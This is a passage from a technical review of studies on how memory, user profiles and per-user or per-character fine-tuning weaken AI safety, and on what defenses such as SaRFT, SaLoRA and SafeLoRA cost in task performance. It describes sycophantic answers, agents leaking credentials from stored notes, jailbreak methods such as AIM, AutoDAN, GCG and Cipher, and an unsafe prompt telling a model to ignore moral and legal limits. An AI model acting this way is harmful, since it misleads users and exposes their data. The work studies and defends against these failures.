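Rewording the requests to suit each persona raised the rate of harmful answers further. With Qwen3-235B and MemOS, the rate was 29.3 percent for the reworded requests and 23.2 percent for the standard ones. Without memory, the rates for the two sets were almost the same, at 11.4 and 11.8 percent, so the combination of memory and personal wording seems to have caused the difference. With GPT-4o-mini, the reworded requests got harmful answers more often even without memory (28.4 compared with 23.1 percent).

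These requests are also more adversarial than "personal phrasing" suggests. The researchers told the language model that wrote them to hide a harmful purpose in a legitimate-looking request. Some real users do this, but it is closer to an attack than asking a blunt question in anger is.

The rates varied widely between personas. In the same test with Qwen3-235B and MemOS, the rate for Evan, whose history consists mainly of daily routines, rose from 6.6 to 15.9 percent. For Deborah, who has lost family and friends and relies on the assistant emotionally, it rose from 15.8 to 40.8 percent. The paper concludes that emotionally dependent users face greater risk. This is plausible, but ten personas are too few to establish it, and the increase for another persona, James, was slightly larger than Deborah's. Each persona also had its own set of reworded requests. Even without memory, the rates ranged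 from 4.9 to 19.0 percent, so part of the difference between personas comes from the requests.

### As memories accumulate

Attack success depends on the number of retrieved memories as well as their subject. In PS-Bench, retrieving ten memories instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate from 25.1 to 31.2 percent with LDAgent and from 26.4 to 31.9 percent with MemOS. More memories make it more likely that one of them fits the request. Adding a description of the user's personality to three retrieved memories raised the rate by another 6 to 7 points, with some of the largest increases in self-harm and medical requests.

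A real assistant's memory also grows over months, but simply counting its mistakes over time can mislead. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed this using the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

To isolate the effect of memory, they built it from the first ℓ interactions, froze it, and gave the assistant the same 40 harmless requests at every length ℓ. They ran each request with and without memory and counted a memory-induced violation only if three things were true: a judge considered the answer with memory unsafe, the judge considered the answer without memory safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored item. The rate is

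q(ℓ) = memory-induced violations at length ℓ / number of test requests

Most of these violations are leaks of private information or promises the assistant had no authority to make. In one example, a medical office assistant answers one diabetic patient with details from another's file. PS-Bench instead measures whether the assistant helps with a harmful request.

The failure rate generally rose as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, it reached about 30 to 50 percent for systems that search the whole history, but stayed around 10 to 20 percent for a system that favors recent items. Most systems still showed the upward trend when past interactions were shuffled, so the stored content seems to matter more than its order. These rates don't measure how often failures occur in practice, because the researchers selected requests that had already caused problems in a pilot run. Randomly chosen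 requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

The formula also counts the violations that memory causes but not those it prevents. If memory caused violations on 10 of the 40 requests and prevented them on 4, q would be 25 percent, but the net increase would be 15 percentage points. A separate comparison found more violations with memory overall, so memory probably does increase violations.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar rise in OpenClaw and SecLaw, two systems in which an agent works directly on the user's computer and keeps its memory in text files. Each of 20 programming tasks involved a note that the agent had written earlier, and following it carelessly would expose a password or other credential. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes from other work. No agent pointed out the problem, and exposures increased with the length of the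 memory in all seven combinations of model and system, most steeply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10 percent (2 of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw and 30 percent (6 of 20) on SecLaw.

The added notes gave the agent no reason to expose a credential, so intent doesn't explain the behavior well. The researchers suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because all of the added text was about configurations and services.

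A memory system may do well on a test of harmful requests and still leak private information. In PS-Bench, Mem0, which stores condensed facts, had the lowest attack success rate for four of the five models. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations in systems that often retrieve summaries. In one of their examples, a summary merges severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees into a range, and the assistant then promises a third employee £20,000. The two lines of research appear to disagree about how a system should store memories, but both results can be true. A condensed fact gives the model less background that could seem to excuse a harmful request, but a summary can obscure whom a fact concerns.

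### Agreement and narrower advice

User context can also make a model too agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. Refusal tests don't detect it, because the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using real conversations from 38 American students. The students asked a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

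The models received these accounts with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
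| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

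Agreement with a user's politics increased only when the model could infer the user's views, whereas general agreeableness could increase without knowledge about the user. Students rated how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. On average, the conversations made no significant difference, but when the model could infer a student's views, the match improved by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

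Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that profiles had a larger effect than memories when they tested 13 models in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Their framework, PRISK, gives each model the same questions with no user context, with a profile of ten attributes, with retrieved memories, or with both. It scores three things from 0 to 100, where higher is better: whether the answer avoids irrelevant personal details, what share of the useful options it mentions, and how well it resists leaning toward the user's preferences. Their results, averaged over the 13 models, are as follows.

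| Measure | No context | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Mentions useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The advice narrowed differently depending on the user's gender, age and health, so two people with the same question could miss different useful suggestions. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8 percent of the responses on contested questions switched sides, which is strong evidence that the stated preference determined the side the model took.

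The comparison with no context exaggerates the harm, though. A model can't mention irrelevant personal details if it has none, so the first baseline is 100 almost by definition. The sycophancy judge measures how far an answer moves from a general answer toward the user's preferences, and personalization is meant to cause some of that movement. Ratings of the answers' usefulness didn't change in proportion to these scores. The comparison between profiles and memories is also uneven, because a filter decided from the question alone whether to retrieve any memories.

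Asking models to first consider whether the personal information was necessary almost eliminated irrelevant details in some models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's score with both kinds of context rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 without context.

Neither study measured refusals or help with dangerous requests, so their results can't be combined with the attack success rates in PS-Bench. But they show that a model can give worse advice without becoming more likely to help with a crime.

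### Why the direction differs

PS-Bench and the AgentHarm tests found opposite effects for the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In PS-Bench, memories raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 9.0 percent to between 21.4 and 30.9 percent. In the AgentHarm tests, a biography lowered its completion of harmful tasks from 38.9 to 32.1 percent. A difference between older and newer models can't explain this disagreement, so the context, the tasks or the measures must be responsible.

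The type of context is the most likely reason. The project coordinator's hobbies give a model no reason to carry out any of the 176 harmful tasks, while a memory system retrieves whatever seems relevant to the request. The theme test in PS-Bench supports this, since the same model gave more harmful answers mainly where the memories matched the request. A safety test that uses only a generic biography could therefore miss the main danger of a memory system. Context can also make a model more cautious. Telling a model that the user is a minor usually made it safer, and student profiles improved the safety ratings in CASTLE.

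Instructions about how to use the context also affect safety. When Vijjini and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that it must tailor its responses to the user's background, the safety part of the bias score rose from 1.34 to 5.41. The model's safety score was 62 percent for Hispanic users and 85 percent for Caucasian users. The differences were much smaller when the prompt only stated the user's identity.

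Added context can lower an agent's harm score without making the agent safer. A chatbot fails if it gives one harmful answer, but an AgentHarm agent has to complete several steps, so anything that interrupts its work lowers the score. The drop in harmless task completion suggests that added context interrupted the work at least sometimes. The leaked credentials on OpenClaw and SecLaw also show that more context doesn't generally make agents safer.

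The choice of measure does not fully explain why results differ between studies. The identity study and PS-Bench both detected harmful responses with a classifier from the Do-Not-Answer project, but identities often raised safety and memories lowered it. In other studies, the measure does limit the possible results. For example, the violation rate used by Al-Tawaha and colleagues can't fall below zero, so it cannot show that memory made an assistant safer.

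Many of the tested models are old. The identity study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and early Mistral models, and PS-Bench relied partly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced even their newest models tested here, so the exact rates probably don't describe current assistants. But newer models haven't been consistently more resistant to these effects. User context had no significant effect on GPT 5.1's agreement with users in the Reddit conflicts, while the later GPT-5.4's score on PRISK's sycophancy test fell from 76 to 10 when it received a profile. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini's score fell less, from 99.5 to 64.6.

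## What training on one person's preferences or one character does to safety

Personalization by training changes a model's weights instead of adding text to its prompt. The two main experiments on it both found that safety declined. One trained reward models on individual users' choices, and the other trained chat models to speak as individual characters.

### The personalization tax in reward models

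Dong and colleagues started with a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on one user's choices at a time and retested it on RewardBench. They also fine-tuned it on all users' pooled choices, which provides a control. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, followed by scores in three RewardBench categories.

| Dataset | Reward model | User's choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
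|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Before fine-tuning | 65 | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| TL;DR | One user | 65 | 93 | 84 | 97 |
| TL;DR | Pooled users | 63 | 87 | 83 | 95 |
| Personal-LLM | Before fine-tuning | 62 | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Personal-LLM | One user | 77 | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| Personal-LLM | Pooled users | 73 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| P-SOUPS | Before fine-tuning | 51 | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| P-SOUPS | One user | 66 | 82 | 77 | 76 |
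| P-SOUPS | Pooled users | 49 | 70 | 58 | 65 |

On TL;DR, which leaves little room for personalization, models trained on one user's preferences were no better at predicting that user's choices, and their safety scores didn't fall. On the other two datasets, they predicted the user's choices 15 points better, but their safety scores fell by 4 points on Personal-LLM and 10 on P-SOUPS.

The paper's abstract reports "up to 20% safety misalignment", but the largest safety loss in a one-user model is 10 points, or 11 percent of the starting score. One-user models lost 20 points only in the chat category, on P-SOUPS. Safety fell by more than 20 points only in the pooled model and a shared model given the user's ID in the prompt, both of which had failed to learn the P-SOUPS users' preferences.

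The pooled model lost more safety than the one-user models on every dataset, although it isn't fitted to any one user, so fitting an individual is probably not the main cause of the loss. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on choices about style and content weakens the earlier safety training, and that contradictory labels make this worse. P-SOUPS users have opposite tastes, so the pooled model learned from conflicting labels. It ended up no better than chance at predicting choices and 22 points worse on safety. The size of the loss should still be measured against the original reward model, because a provider that decides against personalization would normally keep that model.

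The test may understate the loss for a model fitted closely to its user. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues trained one-user models from Llama-2-7B that predicted up to 86 percent of choices on Personal-LLM and 80 percent on P-SOUPS, compared with 77 and 66 percent in this test. However, both datasets that showed a loss have synthetic users, and TL;DR, the only dataset with human annotators, showed none.

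### From a reward model to an assistant

A reward model scores answers rather than writing them, so a 10-point drop in its safety score doesn't mean that an assistant will give harmful answers 10 points more often. RewardBench's safety category also includes harmless requests, and part of the drop could come from the model scoring refusals of those requests above helpful answers.

With best-of-N sampling, a user's reward model can only choose among drafts the language model writes, which limits how much harmful compliance it can cause. Suppose the language model complies with a harmful request in 6 percent of its drafts. If it writes 16 drafts, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.94¹⁶, or 63 percent. A user whose reward model always favors compliance would get a compliant answer 63 percent of the time, while a user whose reward model always favors refusal would almost never get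 one. If only one draft in a thousand complies, even a reward model that always favors compliance can't raise the rate above 1.6 percent.

Training the language model to maximize the user's reward removes this limit, because the model can learn to produce answers it used to produce very rarely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which slows the change but doesn't rule it out.

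A provider can also score safety separately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with one reward model that scores helpfulness and another that penalizes unsafe answers. The safety model was trained on adversarial prompts labeled by experts. If a provider combines a user's reward model with a safety model like this one, the assistant may stay safe even when the user's reward model has become less safe. Dong and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their result is a warning about that component and may not hold for the whole assistant.

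### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large experiment to per-user fine-tuning of chat models, reported in *Beware of Your Po!* They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 95 English-speaking characters, most of them fictional, using RoleBench, a dataset of questions answered in the characters' voices. They then gave every copy the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench.

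The average role score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32. The refusal rate fell from 98.46 to 74.78 percent, even though nobody had added harmful requests to the training data. The adapted models therefore kept about 76 percent of the base model's refusals.

The loss depended heavily on the character. Zhao and colleagues examined ten characters more closely: four mostly good, four mostly bad and two hard to classify. After fine-tuning, the model playing the horror-film murderer Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5 percent of harmful requests. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 percent, Stephen Hawking 88.9 percent and Queen Catherine 94.0 percent. General damage from fine-tuning can't easily explain a 70-point gap between models that started from the same base model and were trained the same way. It may explain part of the average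 loss, though, because fine-tuning on harmless datasets like Alpaca also weakens refusals, and the study has no control model trained on ordinary answers.

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) marked 21 of the 95 characters as villainous and trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures with 0 to 50 percent villain dialogue. As the share of villain dialogue rose, the model got steadily worse at multiple-choice questions about offensiveness and bias, and better at questions about the characters and their style. This supports the link between villains and lost safety, although choosing the safe answer to a multiple-choice question isn't the same as refusing a request.

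Their comparison of nine existing models is less convincing. From a normalized safety score S and role-playing score U, they compute

P_S = e^S / (e^S + e^U), P_U = e^U / (e^S + e^U)

These two proportions always add up to 1, so one falls whenever the other rises, and the formula would show a trade-off in any set of models. If a model improved from 0.5 to 0.9 on safety and from 0.5 to 0.6 on role-playing, P_U would drop from 0.50 to 0.43 even though the model had become better at both.

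Zhao and colleagues' refusal rate also needs careful interpretation, because their judge, GPT-4o, checks only whether an answer explicitly rejects the question. In one example, a user asks what would happen if he gave his mother bleach to drink. The base model explains that it could kill her and recommends medical help, while the model fine-tuned to play Gaston laughs and boasts about how much he drinks. Neither answer is an explicit refusal, but the first is much safer. Harmless jokes in character may have replaced some of the lost refusals, and the study doesn't show how many answers would help someone do harm.

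### How SaRFT works

Zhao and colleagues' defense, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), is designed to find the training examples that most damage safety and limit what the model learns from them.

1. The researchers write two system prompts for the original model. The role prompt gives the character's name and profile and asks the model to imitate the character. The unsafe prompt does the same, but also tells the model to answer everything and ignore moral and legal constraints.
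2. For each training question x and in-character answer y, they compute how much each prompt raises the probability of that answer compared with the original model without a system prompt, π_ref:

   s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

3. They flag the example as "harmful" if s_unsafe is greater than s_role.
4. They fine-tune on all the examples with the loss L = L_CE + λL_KL. The first term, cross-entropy, is lower when the model reproduces the character's answers. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original's. It applies only to the flagged examples, and λ sets its strength for each character.

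π_ref appears in both scores, so it cancels out of the comparison. SaRFT therefore flags an example whenever its answer is more probable under the unsafe prompt than under the role prompt. If the answer's log-probability is −37 under the unsafe prompt and −40 under the role prompt, SaRFT flags the example because the unsafe prompt makes the answer about 20 times as probable.

A flagged answer isn't necessarily dangerous. The role prompt, as printed in the paper, tells the model not to be verbose, formal or polite, and the unsafe prompt leaves out this instruction. The comparison may therefore flag some answers for their formality. This would fit the researchers' inspection of the Hawking data, in which the flagged answers had fewer traces of the character than the others.

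SaRFT flagged about 40 percent of the examples for Freddy Krueger and 41 percent for Gaston, compared with 27 percent for Queen Catherine and 20 percent for Hawking. Roles with more flagged examples tended to produce less safe models, but Freddy's model was much less safe than Gaston's despite having slightly fewer flags.

To test the selection step, Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to an equal number of randomly chosen examples. On Llama, refusal of direct harmful requests averaged 73.0 percent after plain fine-tuning, 82.9 percent with random selection and 87.1 percent with SaRFT. Applying the penalty only to unflagged examples still gave 82.3 percent. About 70 percent of the improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to the original on some of the data, regardless of which examples were chosen. Selection mattered more under jailbreaks, where plain fine-tuning gave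 46.1 percent, random selection 46.4 and SaRFT 62.5. SaRFT's role score was also about 1.3 points higher than random selection's.

### Results on three base models

The main comparison uses full fine-tuning on three base models and averages the results over the ten characters. Among the competing defenses, SEAL ranks the training data to favor safe, high-quality examples, SafeInstr adds some safety examples, and SPPFT freezes the layers that matter most for safety. Vaccine is the defense from the mixed-data experiments. Direct refusal is averaged over three sets of plainly worded harmful requests, and jailbreak refusal is averaged over five attacks.

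| Base model | Method | Role score | Direct refusal (%) | Jailbreak refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 21.5 | 95.1 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 26.6 | 73.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | SEAL | 26.9 | 73.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | SafeInstr | 27.1 | 76.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Vaccine | 26.8 | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | SPPFT | 27.1 | 78.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | SaRFT | 26.9 | 87.1 | 62.5 |
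| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 18.8 | 94.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 26.4 | 81.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SEAL | 26.3 | 81.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeInstr | 26.8 | 82.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Vaccine | 26.7 | 72.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SPPFT | 26.0 | 82.3 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SaRFT | 26.3 | 92.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | 19.9 | 98.1 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain fine-tuning | 28.6 | 91.4 | 33.9 |
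| Gemma-2-9B | SEAL | 28.1 | 91.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SafeInstr | 28.5 | 87.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Vaccine | 28.6 | 71.6 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SPPFT | 28.6 | 90.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SaRFT | 28.7 | 95.2 | 39.5 |

(Three averages differ slightly from the paper's because the printed ones don't match its detailed results: Vaccine's role score on Gemma, and jailbreak refusal for SafeInstr on Qwen and plain fine-tuning on Gemma.)

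Plain fine-tuning lowered refusal of direct requests by 22 points in Llama, 13 in Qwen and 7 in Gemma. SaRFT recovered between 56 and 82 percent of these losses, and its role score stayed within 0.3 points of plain fine-tuning's. With the Vaccine defense, however, Gemma's refusal rate for direct requests was 20 points lower than with no defense.

The defense had a larger drawback with LoRA. Plain LoRA left direct refusal at 83 percent in Llama and Qwen and 86 percent in Gemma. SaRFT raised it to between 93 and 97 percent, but it also lowered the role score by 1.1 to 1.4 points, or 14 to 20 percent of the gain from fine-tuning.

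Defenses that act during generation can lose more of the personalization gain. One called ROSE compares the model's next-token probabilities with those under an unsafe prompt and suppresses tokens that the unsafe prompt makes more likely. Adding ROSE to the fully fine-tuned Llama models brought direct refusal back to 94.5 percent, but the models kept only 2.2 of the 5.1 points they had gained in role score.

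### Why jailbreak refusal rose in two models

After plain fine-tuning, Qwen and Gemma refused fewer direct requests but slightly more jailbreaks. The results for each attack explain most of this pattern. AIM tells the model to play an amoral adviser, and AutoDAN evolves fluent jailbreak prompts automatically. GCG adds an optimized string of tokens to the request. Cipher encodes the request, and CodeChameleon hides it in an encrypted programming task. The table gives refusal rates in percent before and after plain full fine-tuning.

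| Attack | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 100 → 53.2 | 92 → 68.2 | 6 → 7.5 |
| AutoDAN | 100 → 29.9 | 47 → 65.7 | 31 → 12.2 |
| GCG | 90 → 56.6 | 88 → 75.8 | 90 → 71.8 |
| Cipher | 75 → 48.8 | 0 → 20.0 | 25 → 77.5 |
| CodeChameleon | 29 → 42.0 | 1 → 7.0 | 0 → 0.7 |

The increase in average refusal in both models depends on a single attack, Cipher. Without it, average refusal falls from 57.0 to 54.2 percent in Qwen and from 31.8 to 23.1 percent in Gemma. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training weakens the models' ability to read encoded text. If they are right, the higher score reflects lost ability, as in the cipher tests by Xie and colleagues, and shouldn't count as retained safety. The increase isn't stable either, since Gemma's jailbreak refusal fell from 30.4 to 26.0 percent with LoRA.

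### How well characters stand in for users

The role score is a poor measure of per-user fit. Half of this ROUGE-L score measures overlap with ordinary answers written without any character. That half rose by 7.2 points across the 95 models, almost as much as the 8.2-point rise in the half based on the characters' own answers, so much of the gain may come from learning the dataset's general way of answering. RoleBench also has a test of speaking style, but the study did not use it.

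Testing with villains also exaggerates the conflict between personalization and safety. A convincing Freddy Krueger has to be threatening, so some of what makes the portrayal good will look bad to a safety judge, and few people want a murderer as their everyday assistant. Conversely, *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models worse at playing villains. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) uses a character as a defense, training a safety-minded role into the weights to resist jailbreaks.

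Warmth is closer to what an ordinary user might ask for. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on replies from real conversations, which they had rewritten in a warmer style. According to an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the training set had 1,617 conversations and the four open models used LoRA.

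The warm models refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals. But their error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. Training toward a personality can therefore leave refusals intact and still make a model's advice less safe. However, the warm models all learned the same style rather than an individual's preferences.

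No published experiment appears to have trained adapters on real users' data and then tested their safety. Tan and colleagues trained such adapters but measured only how well they fit. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) treats safety as a deployment issue and recommends that safety rules override user preferences and that users be able to switch personalization off.

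Such an experiment would need two controls that these studies suggest. An adapter trained on the same amount of other people's data would separate the effect of the individual's data from the effect of fine-tuning, as the pooled reward model did. A model personalized only through a prompt would show whether training adds enough to justify its risk. Zhao and colleagues found that a role prompt alone provided about a quarter of the gain in role score, but they didn't measure refusals with that prompt.

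The experiment should also include larger models. Zhao and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning changed compliance more in small models than in larger ones. The 24-point loss in the 95 character models may therefore overstate the loss in a large commercial assistant.

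## What defenses against harmful fine-tuning cost in task performance

With LoRA, SaRFT preserved refusals but reduced the gain in role score. Researchers have tested most other defenses on mathematics, news classification or summarization, and report the drop in performance as lost "utility". That word covers three different losses: a defense can make the model worse at everything before any user trains it, keep the model from fully learning the user's task, or make the model harder to train at all.

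### Three costs under one name

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists conditions for a hardened model. The model should resist harmful training, perform about as well as before on a reference dataset (stability), and learn a harmless dataset about as well as the original model in a similar number of training steps (trainability). The paper treats trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But trainability is essential for personalization by training, because a model that can't be fine-tuned can't learn anything about Mara that way.

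With A for accuracy on the user's task, the three costs are:

- general cost = the original model's score on unrelated tests − the hardened model's score on them
- task cost = A(adapted) − A(defended)
- trainability cost = the original model's gain in A from a fixed amount of harmless training − the hardened model's gain

Suppose training raises an ordinary model's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent and a hardened model's from 50 to 72 percent. The hardened model's final accuracy is 8 points lower because it started 10 points lower. It gained 22 points from training, compared with 20 for the ordinary model, so hardening didn't make it less trainable. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the final accuracies.

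### Hardening before release

Defenses such as Vaccine and Booster change the model before any user trains it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent one, BECON. Like Antibody, it looks for weights at which a small training step on harmful answers has little effect. It also tries to raise the condition number κ, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the harmful loss. For well-behaved losses, a standard result is that the squared distance to the attacker's goal after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. After 100 steps, that limit is below 0.003 percent of the starting value for κ = 10, but still about 90 percent for κ = 1,000.

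This is only an upper limit, so a large κ doesn't guarantee slow learning. In a test with 20 percent harmful data, raising κ alone lowered the share of harmful responses from 23.9 to 20.1 percent. Flattening the loss alone lowered it to 10.4 percent, and doing both lowered it to 3.7 percent.

A defense can lower task performance because harmful and harmless examples train the same weights. BECON left Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged (45.7 to 45.1 percent) and raised it from 38.9 to 42.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But accuracy fell from 76.3 to 71.7 on ARC's science questions and from 59.0 to 55.3 on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage. After harmless fine-tuning, the model hardened with BECON scored 4.4 points higher than the original on AGNews, a news classification task, and 2.2 points lower on GSM8K mathematics.

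BECON's 16.0 percent on GSM8K is below the 18.2 percent of the model without hardening, but it looks like a gain when compared with the 12.2 percent of the undefended model in the mixed-data experiments. That undefended model had first gone through ordinary safety training, which apparently lowered math accuracy more than BECON did.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit and study that tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, reports much larger losses in general performance. One of the models is a Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with TAR, a method that trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Before any tampering, it scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

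Some of this drop comes from formatting, because the TAR model left out the answer letter in 22 percent of its responses. A more lenient grader raised its score to 24 percent, which still leaves a gap of about 20 points. TAR's developers had reported a fall from 67.3 to 54.7 percent on the original MMLU, so the loss isn't limited to the new test.

Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of two Llama-3-8B models from between 38 and 46 percent to between 7 and 9 percent, no better than guessing among ten options. The CTRL model repeated answers from the worked examples in its prompt. Hossain and colleagues then trained a model on the same mix of data without CTRL's curation, and it failed in the same way. So the data or the training settings probably caused the failure, and the idea behind CTRL may be sound.

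The T-Vaccine paper measured harmless abilities only after fine-tuning on a particular task. This can completely miss a general loss of ability, because a model can do well on that test and still be nearly useless to someone who never fine-tunes it.

Better settings reduce these losses. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defenses against a weak attack, the drop in MMLU-Pro shrank in five of six cases. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the drop went from 14 points to 8. Neither defense withstood a full-strength attack, before or after tuning, so a provider would still be giving up task performance for protection that a determined attacker can remove.

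### Constraining the adapter during training

Defenses that act during fine-tuning add safety examples, penalize certain changes (as SaRFT does) or restrict what the adapter can change. SaLoRA does the last of these with a fixed matrix C:

h = W′x + CBAx, where C = I − UUᵀ

The columns of U are the 32 directions in which a layer responds most strongly to harmful prompts paired with refusals. Multiplying by C removes those directions from the adapter's output. W′ is the original weight matrix, corrected so that the model starts out unchanged.

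In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the adapter loses less than 1 percent of its directions. The lost directions may still matter for more than safety, because a harmful prompt is also ordinary English, and the layer's strongest responses to it may encode grammar or topic as well as harmfulness.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-chat-7B on commonsense questions and tested it on eight reasoning tasks. PiSSA in the table is a variant of LoRA with no safety component. It starts the adapter from the main components of the original weights instead of from zero. Each cell gives average accuracy and then the share of harmful responses, both in percent.

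| Adapter rank | LoRA | PiSSA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2 / 7.8 | 61.2 / 5.8 | 62.9 / 0.0 |
| 32 | 60.5 / 5.8 | 61.9 / 9.4 | 62.3 / 1.4 |
| 64 | 62.8 / 8.5 | 65.9 / 10.1 | 65.7 / 0.7 |

SaLoRA beats plain LoRA on both measures at every rank, so it appears to improve task performance. But SaLoRA also has a better starting point, which it computes from the user's training data. Li and colleagues found that without this starting point, SaLoRA was less accurate than plain LoRA. They suggest that SaLoRA's filter interferes with training and the starting point makes up for it.

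A fair estimate of how much the filter lowers task performance would give both methods the same starting point. PiSSA is the closest comparison in the study, and SaLoRA's average ranges from 1.7 points above PiSSA's to 0.2 below. SaLoRA's average advantage over LoRA also depends heavily on one task. At rank 32, SaLoRA scored 47.6 percent on HellaSwag and LoRA scored 31.1, but SaLoRA was slightly behind on the other seven tasks together. The filter itself therefore seems to lower performance somewhat, and a good starting point can hide the loss.

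### Projecting the update afterwards

SafeLoRA edits the adapter after fine-tuning, without changing the training itself. For each layer, it takes the difference between the model's weights before and after safety training, and treats this difference as the safe region of weight space. It then projects the adapter's update onto that region. If the similarity between the projected and original updates falls below a threshold, SafeLoRA uses the projected update.

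If an update is (3, 4) and the safe region is the first axis, the update's projection is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeLoRA keeps only the projection and loses anything useful the model learned along the second axis. If the threshold is 0.5, it keeps the whole update, including any damage to safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with plain LoRA on four models and four harmless tasks. For LoRA, they chose the most accurate checkpoint saved under different settings. For SafeLoRA, they chose both the most accurate checkpoint and the safest, and several conclusions depend on which of the two is compared with LoRA. Each cell gives task accuracy and then the share of harmful responses, in percent.

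| Task | Model | Base | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | Llama-1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| GSM8k | Llama-8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| GSM8k | Qwen-4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
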